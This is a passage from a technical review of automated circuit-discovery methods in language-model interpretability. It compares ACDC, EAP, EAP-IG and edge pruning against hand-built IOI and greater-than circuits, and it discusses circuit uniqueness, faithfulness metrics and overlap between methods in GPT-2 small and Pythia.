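The most direct way to count the circuits that work is to test every subgraph, but this is impossible in GPT-2 small, whose 32,491 edges have 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did it for much smaller networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their main example is a multi-layer perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one input is true). They ran each subgraph with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 subgraphs had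 perfect accuracy.

They then interpreted each of the 85 circuits by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 each. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that respond to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithm predicts. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

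As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

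These results show that a circuit with zero error need not be the only one, but we can infer much less from them about how much the working circuits in a language model differ. Adding a harmless edge to a working circuit produces another circuit in the count, so the 85 XOR circuits are not 85 separate mechanisms, and they could all share a core. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit can easily pass the test by accident. The two trends in the data lead to opposite predictions for a language model, which is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large models, but they think anyone who believes this should show why it would disappear.

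A complete search is feasible in a language model if the units are few and coarse. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 attention heads with the most influence on IOI. They did this in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture and training recipe that differed only in random seed. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a second prompt and recorded how often the model gave the second prompt's answer.

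With a pass mark of 90%, GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five models needed two. A further search over all 144 heads found that no pair passed in GPT-2 small and exactly one pair passed in each of the others.

This is limited evidence for uniqueness because the test differs from a test of faithfulness. The substituted outputs already contain whatever earlier components computed from the second prompt, so a pair of late heads can pass no matter how the information reached them. An edge circuit has to include that route, and there may be many possible routes even if the last step has no alternative.

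The count also depends on the threshold for success, since a second pair that succeeded 89% of the time would not be counted. With a threshold of 95%, the models that differed only in seed needed either two or three heads. In one model, the number rose from two to three and then returned to two during the second half of training.

A cutoff on faithfulness has the same weakness, because a tiny change in score can decide which circuit counts as the smallest faithful one. Close calls also take more interventions to settle. He et al. show that the number of interventions needed to establish that some set passes grows with the inverse square of the best set's distance from the threshold, so halving that distance requires about four times as many.

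### The subset-sum argument

Chen, Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that large transformers have several faithful circuits with little overlap. Their Theorem A.4 makes three assumptions:

- Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and an ablated edge contributes zero. The proof ignores layer normalisation.
- The model is locally linear. A circuit's logits equal a fixed reference value plus a fixed contribution from each edge it keeps, with an error of at most η.
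- The model has a decision margin. On every prompt, its top logit leads all others by at least γ, and a circuit changes each logit by at most δ, where δ is less than γ/2. The top logit can then lose at most δ and a rival can gain at most δ, so the answer stays the same.

Under these assumptions, finding two circuits with the same effect becomes a problem about sums:

1. For each edge, list its contribution to every logit on every prompt. The list has D entries, where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits. A circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists.
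2. Divide the space of possible sums into cells of width δ. If no entry is larger than B in absolute value, the sums for circuits with s edges fall into at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ cells.
3. Count the circuits. A graph with E edges has C(E, s) circuits of size s, where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s edges from E. If C(E, s) is greater than K, at least two circuits must share a cell, so their summed contributions differ by at most δ in every entry.
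4. Let V be an upper bound on the number of circuits of size s whose IoU with a given circuit is above some small value τ. If C(E, s) / K > 1 + V, some cell contains two circuits with an IoU of τ or less.
5. Apply the margin. If both circuits stay close enough to the full model, including the linearity error, they give the same answers as the full model on every prompt.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 5. Two circuits in the same cell have nearly the same effect, but that effect need not be close to the full model's, because two circuits that fail in the same way would also share a cell. Closeness to the full model comes from the margin assumption, not from the counting. The theorem as stated also assumes that a matching pair with low overlap exists, while the counting is meant to show when one does.

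The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, or 156 in GPT-2 small, so there are at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The formula for K gives at least 2ᴰ, so the condition can hold only if D is below 156. That allows at most 77 prompts, even if only the logits of the two names are of interest. A finer graph would raise this limit. Prompts from one template are similar, so real circuits may occupy far fewer cells than the formula allows, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

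Local linearity is doubtful as well, because keeping only a sparse circuit removes most of the model, which is not a local change. A linear model also contains only ADDER gates, so the theorem describes the same situation as the ten-edge example above, where many small sets of contributions keep the correct answer ranked first. It does not cover OR gates or backups.

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would show only that, among a vast number of subgraphs, at least one pair has low overlap. It would not show how common such pairs are, or whether ACDC or EAP would ever return one. Each method searches in a particular way, and they could all return similar subgraphs. The argument is a reason not to assume that an accurate subgraph is unique, but it cannot explain why two particular methods disagree.

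### Would completeness leave only one circuit?

Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but they suggest, without proof, that a circuit that is both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique". The gate analysis supports this. The best faithfulness requires every AND and ADDER edge, and the best completeness requires every OR and ADDER edge, so only the circuit containing every edge of every gate achieves both.

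Whether a circuit counts as complete depends on how researchers test completeness. Wang and colleagues removed the same components from the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. This test can reveal a missing OR input. If either of two inputs is enough to produce the behavior but the circuit includes only one, removing that input breaks the circuit but not the full model.

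Hanna and colleagues say the test is demanding to run and that it is unclear how to choose sensibly what to remove. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also found it noisy. For ACDC circuits, the score averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6 when they used five random removals, and 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 when they used 30.

They prefer to remove the whole circuit from the model and measure the damage, which gave a standard deviation of only 0.13. However, this test is easier to pass. Suppose circuits A and B are both faithful and share a few essential edges, but most of their edges differ. Removing either circuit also disables the other, because it removes the shared edges. The model then fails, and both circuits appear complete. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe their low-overlap circuits as complete based on this kind of test, so their result doesn't contradict the stricter version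 of the claim by Hanna and colleagues.

If A and B shared no edges, removing A would leave B intact. The model could then fail only if edges outside both circuits interfered with B.

### Three readings of high faithfulness and low overlap

Two faithful circuits that share few edges may each capture part of the same redundant computation. Each circuit would then include enough of the duplicated parts to work, and the methods would differ in which duplicates they keep. Bayat Makou and colleagues take a similar view of the circuits they found by varying the input, describing discovery as sampling from a class of circuits that differ in structure but perform the same function.

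The circuits may instead perform separate computations, each sufficient on its own to produce the right answer. On IOI, for instance, a model could raise the score of the name that appears once or lower the score of the name that appears twice.

The circuits may also be ablation artefacts that work only because of the values the test puts on the missing edges. Under resampling, a subgraph might depend on information that the clean and corrupted prompts share. Under zero ablation, it might succeed only because zeroing the edges puts the model in an unusual state.

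These readings lead to different predictions:

| Test | Partial samples | Separate computations | Ablation artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the union of both circuits | Faithful, and more complete than either | Faithful, though the score may exceed the full model's if the two effects add | May be less faithful than either |
| Examine the intersection | Contains the steps that have no duplicate | Contains mainly general-purpose edges, such as input to first MLP | Contains mainly general-purpose edges and chance matches |
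| Remove one circuit's unshared edges from the full model | Little damage, but much more if the other's go too | Little damage, but much more if the other's go too | Little damage, even if both sets go |
| Interchange signals at corresponding steps | The signals play the same role in both circuits | No consistent correspondence | The signals have little effect in the full model |

The removal test should leave the shared edges in place, because removing them may make both circuits fail on any of the three readings. Even then, the test cannot show whether the circuits are partial samples or separate computations, because in both cases the remaining circuit can still perform the task. Unions are not much better at distinguishing the two, and intersections help only if researchers know what the shared edges do.

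Interchange interventions test more directly whether two circuits share a computation. A researcher could choose two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, find where each circuit represents that fact, and swap the signal there between the prompts. If the circuits share a computation, the swap should change the answer in the same way in both. Different effects would count against a shared computation more strongly than the same effect would support one, because Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms each matched the same network perfectly.

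Changing the ablation is another way to check for artefacts. If a circuit is faithful under resampling but not under mean ablation, or not with a different set of corrupted prompts, its faithfulness probably depends on the values the ablated edges carry.

Backup heads are easy to mistake for artefacts because removing a backup from the intact model does little, as one would expect of an artefact. The difference appears only when researchers remove the main head first and then the backup. More than one explanation may also apply to the same pair of circuits, for example if they keep different duplicates of an early step and one of them relies on a backup head later on.

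## Agreement with the hand-built circuits

In 2023 and 2024, researchers who introduced a discovery method usually compared its results with a reference circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand, then ranked methods by how well each one recovered that circuit. These rankings were the first comparisons between methods, but they measured agreement between the methods only indirectly.

### The IOI circuit

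Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the output. Their main tool, path patching, replaces what a head sends along chosen paths with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
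|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | At the last word, read this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
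| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are ablated |

The circuit has three name movers, two negative name movers, eight backup name movers and four S-inhibition heads. The other nine heads belong to the three groups that detect the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do. For example, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position, and that the position signal matters more.

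With everything else mean-ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and with fewer early heads, left a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness wasn't the reason for including all 26. Wang and colleagues added the backup heads because knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by just 5%.

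The hand-built circuit keeps all the MLPs intact. Removing any one MLP other than the first did little harm to the model's performance, but removing all the later ones together stopped it from doing the task. The model therefore needs some of these MLPs, but the circuit doesn't show which ones or how they connect to the heads.

To score edge-based methods, Conmy and colleagues had to turn this circuit into a list of edges. Wherever the original diagram linked two groups, they connected every head in one group to every head in the other. They also added all links between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. The result has 1,041 edges. Each of the 26 heads has at least 12 possible links to MLPs, so at least 312 of the edges involve MLPs, which Wang and colleagues didn't analyse. On the one sentence template that Conmy and colleagues used, this circuit had a logit difference of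 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien built the greater-than reference in 2023. According to Conmy and colleagues, early components in this circuit respond to the last two digits of the start year, and attention heads in the middle layers help identify its value. MLPs in the last four layers then raise the scores of larger two-digit endings. Unlike the IOI reference, this circuit includes MLPs.

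The edge version has 262 edges, but this number depends on which of the original circuit's links are counted. The original circuit links all earlier layers to the queries of the middle-layer heads. These links would have made up more than half of the edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from early MLPs. Their version had a probability difference of 72% on a sample where the full model had 84%.

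ACDC's best-known result comes from this task. All 68 edges it selected were in the hand-built circuit, and they covered all five types of component. But the edge version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out most of them, and the IoU is at most 0.26. Similarly, all nine heads in the small IOI circuit from ACDC belong to the 26-head reference, but the other 17 are missing, so the IoU among heads is 0.35.

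### ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance

Conmy and colleagues treated recovery as a classification problem in which edges in the reference are positives and all other edges are negatives. The true-positive rate is the share of reference edges that a method finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second as the setting that controls circuit size varies (τ for ACDC, λ for subnetwork probing). The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random guessing.

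The third method in the comparison was head importance scoring (HISP), the older gradient method that found neither head in the OR-gate test. HISP ranks nodes, and its size setting is the number it keeps. These are the edge AUCs for the two GPT-2 tasks:

| Loss | Ablation | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | resample | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| KL | resample | greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
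| task metric | resample | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| task metric | resample | greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| KL | zero | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| KL | zero | greater-than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| task metric | zero | IOI | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |
| task metric | zero | greater-than | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |

ACDC does best on both tasks with its standard settings, KL divergence and resampling. Over all eight rows, however, HISP has the highest AUC four times, ACDC three times and subnetwork probing once. On IOI with resampling, switching from KL divergence to logit difference lowers ACDC's AUC by 0.28, while the gap between ACDC and subnetwork probing under KL divergence is only 0.05. The choice of loss therefore mattered more here than the choice between these two algorithms.

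The HISP results under KL divergence are hard to interpret. The published HISP formula should give every node the same score under this loss, for the same reason that EAP cannot use KL divergence.

A method can have an AUC below 0.5 without doing worse than chance, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve with pessimistic steps. These steps give a low area if no setting recovers many reference edges without also adding many others. For example, every edge in ACDC's 68-edge greater-than circuit was correct, but the same loss and ablation gave an AUC of 0.461. The AUC summarises the whole range of thresholds, while researchers usually study a circuit from just one.

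Subnetwork probing and HISP choose nodes, so scoring them on edges puts them at a disadvantage. Conmy and colleagues therefore scored nodes as well. ACDC still had the highest AUCs with KL divergence and resampling, at 0.880 on IOI and 0.890 on greater-than. With logit difference on IOI, its AUC was 0.777 for nodes but 0.589 for edges, so its choice of components matched the reference much better than its choice of connections.

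A method can also have a high AUC but match the reference poorly, because reference edges are so rare. GPT-2 small has about 31,900 edges outside the IOI reference. A method that finds 80% of the reference edges with a false-positive rate of 5% would have a good point on its ROC curve. But its circuit would contain 833 correct edges and about 1,590 others, giving an IoU with the reference of 0.32.

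### EAP and edge pruning

Syed and colleagues used the same design to compare EAP with ACDC, run with each of its two losses, on IOI, greater-than and the docstring task. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks and the highest average AUC. ACDC with KL divergence had the highest AUC on the third task.

They also grouped the IOI scores by the role of each edge's source head. Edges from duplicate-token, previous-token, induction and S-inhibition heads had scores centred on zero, while edges from name movers and negative name movers had larger scores, in the directions their roles suggest. A short list of top EAP edges is therefore likely to match the reference best at the last step, where heads write to the output, and could miss much of the earlier computation.

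Overall, EAP-IG matched the reference circuits at least as well as EAP. Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared the top 1 to 200 edges from each method. EAP-IG did better on both nodes and edges for greater-than, and the two methods recovered edges about equally well for IOI. The IOI comparison left out MLPs because their place in the circuit is unclear. Conmy and colleagues had included them, so the two papers used different IOI reference circuits.

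Bhaskar and colleagues tested edge pruning mainly for faithfulness. They used IOI sentences from 30 templates and scored each circuit on prompts not used to find it. With 200 training examples and 96.6% of edges removed, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for edge pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. For comparison, choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69.

Edge pruning was also more faithful than ACDC and EAP on greater-than, especially in small circuits. On IOI with only one template, it was about as faithful as the other two in large circuits and slightly more faithful in small ones.

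In these results, ACDC did much better than EAP on IOI, whereas EAP had the higher average AUC against the references. The papers used different prompts and corruptions, so this isn't a direct reversal, but it does suggest that a method that is better at recovering a reference circuit isn't necessarily better at preserving the model's behaviour.

Scoring against a fixed reference also penalises small circuits. On IOI, edge pruning found a circuit of about 390 edges (98.8% removed) that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit of about 1,040 edges (96.8% removed). The reference is almost exactly the size of the ACDC circuit, so even if every edge in the smaller circuit belonged to the reference, its true-positive rate would be only 37%.

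### High overlap with low faithfulness

A method can find nearly all the nodes in the reference circuit and still produce a circuit that doesn't work. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the reference's nodes. The faithfulness of these circuits was 0% on IOI and 51% on greater-than.

A node counts as found if any of its edges is in the circuit, even if the edges that bring it useful information are missing. Overlap scores weight all edges equally, but leaving out a single edge can make a circuit much less faithful, as when EAP omitted the edge from the input to the first MLP on subject–verb agreement. At about 250 edges, the EAP circuit for that task had more overlap than the EAP-IG circuit with a circuit built from measured single-edge effects, yet it was far less faithful.

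### Two good matches can differ from each other

Two methods may both recover a reference well but not agree closely with each other. Suppose each returns a circuit of 1,041 edges, the size of the IOI reference, that contains 80% of the reference. Each circuit then has 833 edges inside the reference and 208 outside it.

Each circuit leaves out 208 reference edges. If the circuits have no omitted edges in common, they share 1,041 − 208 − 208 = 625 reference edges. If they also have no edges in common outside the reference, their union has 1,041 + 1,041 − 625 = 1,457 edges, and their IoU is 625 / 1,457, or 0.43.

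More generally, if two circuits are as large as the reference and each contains a fraction r of it, where r is at least one half, their IoU can be as low as

(2r − 1) / (3 − 2r)

This minimum is 0.67 when r is 0.9 and 0 when r is 0.5, since each circuit could then contain a different half of the reference and share no edges with the other. The maximum is 1 for any r, because the methods could return identical circuits. Two similar AUCs are even less informative, because they don't show how many reference edges either method finds at a particular circuit size.

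When two methods both include an edge that the reference lacks, they agree with each other, but the edge counts as a false positive for each. In a larger IOI circuit, for example, ACDC included heads 9.2 and 11.11 (the first number is the layer), which are not among the 26 heads in the hand-built circuit. Comparison with the reference can't show whether ACDC included these heads by mistake or the reference omitted them.

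### How far to trust the references

The hand-built circuits are probably incomplete. When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness, removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads affected the circuit and the full model about equally. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the full model's normal score. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. Conmy and colleagues likewise warn that the hand-built circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones.

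The reference circuits also reflect the ablations that researchers used to find them. Subnetwork probing's AUC of 0.163 on greater-than under zero ablation could mean that the method failed or that it selected edges that matter only when the missing signals are set to zero, and the AUC doesn't show which.

The IOI reference is an especially weak standard for edges. To find the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues patched each candidate head's paths to all the name movers together. Their result shows that head 7.3 influences the name movers as a group, but not which of the three it mainly feeds. The edge version of the reference assumes that all four S-inhibition heads feed all three name movers, for a total of 12 edges. If the model relied on only five of these, a method that found exactly those five would be scored as missing the other seven.

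Researchers have tried to avoid relying on reference circuits that might be wrong by testing methods on models built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a small transformer whose correct edges are known in advance. With zero ablation, ACDC and edge pruning both perfectly recovered two such circuits, of 10 and 15 edges. With resampling, ACDC's AUC was 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other, a drop that errors in the reference can't explain. Success on these tiny models is weak evidence about GPT-2 small, where the circuits are much larger and may contain backups.

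Despite these problems, some researchers defend the practice. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, their course notes on the ACDC and EAP papers, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) describe ACDC's results as relatively poor, but Atkinson thinks that the idea of testing automated methods against ground-truth circuits "has held up reasonably well". Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with a trusted reference could measure completeness, which a faithfulness score can't, but they doubt that the existing references are reliable enough.

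The hand-built circuits remain the only standard for these two tasks that assigns roles to components, which makes some mismatches easier to interpret. For example, a circuit that omits four of the eight backup name movers is missing some duplicates of one step. A circuit that omits all four S-inhibition heads is missing just as many heads, but it lacks the only known link between detecting the repeated name and choosing the other name.

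## Measured overlap between methods

Comparing each method with a hand-built circuit puts only loose limits on how well two methods agree. Few researchers have compared the methods' circuits directly, edge by edge or node by node. The most informative comparison uses a copying task in Pythia. For GPT-2 small, the published results are mostly overlaps with a third ranking and counts of the heads each method keeps.

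### A copying task in five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues used literal sequence copying. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target, because the target followed those five words the first time. Meaning and grammar don't help, so the model has to find the earlier passage and copy from it. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random words, which removes any reason to predict the target.

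The main question was whether circuits for common words differ from circuits for rare ones. The dataset had five versions. Four used words from a single frequency band, and the fifth mixed the bands in proportion to how often the words occur in Pythia's training data. Running ACDC on three samples of 1,500 prompts per version, for each of five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. The four larger models rank the target first on at least 92.9% of prompts. Pythia-70m does so on only 30 to 67%, depending on the frequency band, so its circuits are harder to interpret.

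ACDC was run on the mixed dataset at 11 thresholds, and one threshold was chosen for each model by weighing circuit size against KL divergence. The threshold for Pythia-410m was 0.00025, but the resulting circuit's KL divergence was 0.29, more than a thousand times higher, because ACDC had removed about 77,000 edges and the small increases in divergence added up.

They then compared these circuits with EAP and EAP-IG circuits of the same size, made from the top-ranked edges. The overlap with ACDC was between 0.28 and 0.60 for both gradient methods. The table gives the EAP-IG results by model and the IoU expected for two random circuits of the same density. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the target first.

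| Model | Edges kept | IoU of EAP-IG with ACDC | IoU by chance | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 42% | 24% |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.42 | 0.07 | 92% | 15% |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.32 | 0.02 | 96% | 9% |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.36 | 0.05 | 93% | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.28 | 0.01 | 88% | 2% |

Overlap mostly falls as the models get larger, but Pythia-1b is an exception. It has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, so its graph has 10,009 edges, compared with 80,581 for Pythia-410m. Sorting the models by the share of edges kept puts their IoUs in order, with no exceptions.

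Some of the decline is therefore an effect of density. Relative to chance, agreement rises with sparsity, from about 3 times chance in Pythia-70m to about 20 times in Pythia-1.4b. But density doesn't explain the whole decline, because the IoU still drops from 0.51 to 0.27 when it is rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is identical circuits.

An IoU of 0.28 can sound lower than it is. When two circuits are the same size and have an IoU of J, the share of edges they have in common is

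2J / (1 + J)

The two methods' circuits share 75% of their edges in Pythia-70m and 44% in Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, where each circuit has about 2,260 edges and about 990 are in both. Two ACDC circuits from different samples of the same frequency band have an IoU of only 0.39 in that model, so much of the disagreement could arise without any change of method.

ACDC and EAP-IG seem to disagree mainly on marginal edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked up ACDC's edges in the EAP-IG ranking. Depending on the model, 59% to 84% of the edges that ACDC chose for only one of the five datasets fell outside an EAP-IG circuit of the same size. Edges that ACDC chose for all five datasets ranked much higher. Most of the single-dataset edges (75% to 93%) involved attention heads.

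### Equal size and equal faithfulness

These IoUs compare an ACDC circuit that performs the task with an EAP-IG circuit that mostly fails at it in the four larger models. They show that the two methods rank edges differently, but they give little evidence of whether a working EAP-IG circuit would resemble ACDC's.

The accuracy test is strict because the target must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. In IOI, the right name usually has to score higher than only one other name. An EAP-IG circuit in Pythia could therefore raise the target's probability a lot and still have near-zero accuracy. The edge selection method may also have hurt EAP-IG. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a list of top-scoring edges can be disconnected, which is one reason they preferred ACDC.

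EAP-IG can do much better in other settings. In one task from Hanna and colleagues, GPT-2 small has to name a category, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". Using KL divergence as the loss and greedy search instead of top-n selection, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, about 6% of the graph.

Bayat Makou and colleagues let EAP-IG keep more edges in Pythia until its circuits retained about half of the full model's accuracy. In Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b this took three times as many edges as ACDC had used, and in Pythia-1.4b it took five times as many.

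Enlarging one circuit also lowers the highest IoU the pair can reach. If EAP-IG keeps k times as many edges as ACDC, that maximum is 1/k. More generally, if the larger circuit contains a fraction c of ACDC's edges,

IoU = c / (1 + k − c)

The comparison of enlarged circuits reports their accuracy but not their overlap with ACDC. The equal-size results still set a lower limit on that overlap. An EAP-IG circuit taken from the top of a ranked list contains every smaller circuit from the same list, so c cannot fall as the circuit grows. The last two columns below follow from this limit and the formula.

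| Model | EAP-IG size relative to ACDC | EAP-IG accuracy | Possible containment | Possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1.5 times | 36% | 0.75 to 1 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Pythia-160m | 2 times | 49% | 0.59 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Pythia-410m | 3 times | 58% | 0.48 to 1 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b | 3 times | 58% | 0.53 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 5 times | 60% | 0.44 to 1 | 0.08 to 0.20 |

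In Pythia-1.4b, the IoU would fall from 0.28 to 0.20 even if the extra edges included every ACDC edge that EAP-IG had missed. From IoU alone, a reader would conclude that the methods agreed less, even though EAP-IG's circuit would now contain all of ACDC's. Containment would reflect this by rising from 0.44 to 1.

Containment needs its own baseline because the enlarged EAP-IG circuit has about 14% of all edges in Pythia-1.4b and 46% in Pythia-70m. A random set of edges of the same size in either model would, on average, contain the same share of ACDC's edges. A containment of 0.6 would therefore be good evidence of agreement in Pythia-1.4b but weak evidence in Pythia-70m.

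EAP-IG's enlarged circuits are still less accurate than ACDC's, at 60% compared with 88% in Pythia-1.4b. A researcher could close the gap by enlarging EAP-IG's circuit further or by raising ACDC's threshold until its accuracy fell to 60%. These two methods might give different overlaps, because the first would add many low-ranked EAP-IG edges and the second would leave only the edges ACDC removes last. Reporting overlap at several levels of faithfulness would be better than picking one.

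### How the test changes the score

Matching circuits on faithfulness assumes that faithfulness is a fairly stable property of a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that it depends heavily on the details of the test. They list six choices a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or into separate query, key and value inputs
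- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to remove clean signals from a clean run or restore them to a corrupted run
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies that had located behaviours inside language models, and no two had made the same six choices.

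Wang and colleagues tested their hand-built IOI circuit by mean-ablating nodes, treating token positions separately, and found that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. A later study kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Ablating at every position gave lower scores, as did replacing mean ablation with resampling, although the effect of resampling wasn't statistically significant for edges. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating edges at specified positions, the test that best fits the original description of the circuit, gave a median score well above 100%.

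A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 85%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging prompt by prompt also gave considerably higher scores for the real circuit, with a few prompts reaching tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Two methods could therefore return circuits that both average 87% but succeed on different prompts.

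The replacement value is probably the most important of these choices for comparing methods, because it also determines which edges a method should find. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with two of the small transformers that Tracr compiles from programs. One of the programs outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. An edge from the input to a head in the second layer carries only token positions, which are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so resampling the edge changes nothing. Setting the edge to zero removes the positions, and the program fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

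Conmy and colleagues scored both the zero-ablation and the resampling runs against the edges needed under zero ablation. This explains why ACDC had AUCs of only 0.679 and 0.200 on these programs under resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed under resampling as the reference, ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring all recovered both circuits perfectly. They had also altered the last two methods to choose edges instead of nodes.

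At the right setting, three quite different algorithms return the same edges, for an IoU of 1. This is good evidence that mismatched settings alone can make algorithms disagree. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 small, because the program that counts x's uses only four nodes, and a compiled program is unlikely to contain the backups and duplicated steps that make methods diverge in a trained model.

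Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For IOI, they suggest zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to those who take that mechanism for granted and want to know what determines which name the model outputs. Zero-ablation and mean-ablation circuits for IOI could differ because they are answers to different questions.

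### Testing edges or testing their sources

Scores also depend on which edges a test keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level tests, which keep only the selected edges, from source-level tests, which keep every outgoing edge of the selected edges' source nodes. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges when query, key and value inputs count separately, so if a circuit includes just one of them, a source-level test also keeps the other 408.

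The reported inflation in accuracy of up to 85 percentage points comes from testing a shared core, the edges that ACDC chose for all five datasets in a given model. In Pythia-1.4b, this core had an accuracy of about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test. In Pythia-70m, the difference was 22 points. The inflation would have to be much smaller for complete ACDC circuits in the larger models, since those circuits already score 88% or more at the edge level.

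A source-level test can also hide disagreement completely. If two circuits have the same source nodes but no edges in common, the test runs the same subgraph for both and gives them the same score. If two methods then appear to find "equally faithful" circuits with little edge overlap, this is partly because the test restored the edges on which the circuits differed.

### Overlap with measured edge effects in GPT-2 small

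For GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with a slower method that both try to approximate. They ablated each edge by itself, measured the change in the task metric and ranked the edges by the size of the effect. This is usually called activation patching. They then took the top n edges from two rankings and calculated

overlap at n = number of edges in both lists / n

for every n up to 400. Because the lists are the same length, this is the same as containment. It is more generous than IoU, since an overlap of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33.

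On average, EAP-IG had an advantage over EAP only for lists of up to about 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues plotted the overlaps but did not tabulate them. They compared each gradient method only with activation patching, so their results don't include an IoU between EAP and EAP-IG.

Activation patching isn't a standard of correctness, because it tests each edge with the rest of the model intact and so handles OR gates poorly, as EAP does. Hanna and colleagues warn that it may find less accurate circuits than ACDC. Its results also varied by task. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, its circuits quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8 as they grew, while those of EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. On greater-than, it had no clear lead, and EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 at small circuit sizes.

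Dead edges also affect these comparisons, because removing them leaves circuits of different sizes. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's 1,000-edge circuit shrank to 807 edges, while EAP-IG's shrank to 916 with the task metric and 970 with KL divergence. The IoU between the 807-edge and 970-edge circuits therefore could not exceed 0.83.

### S-inhibition heads

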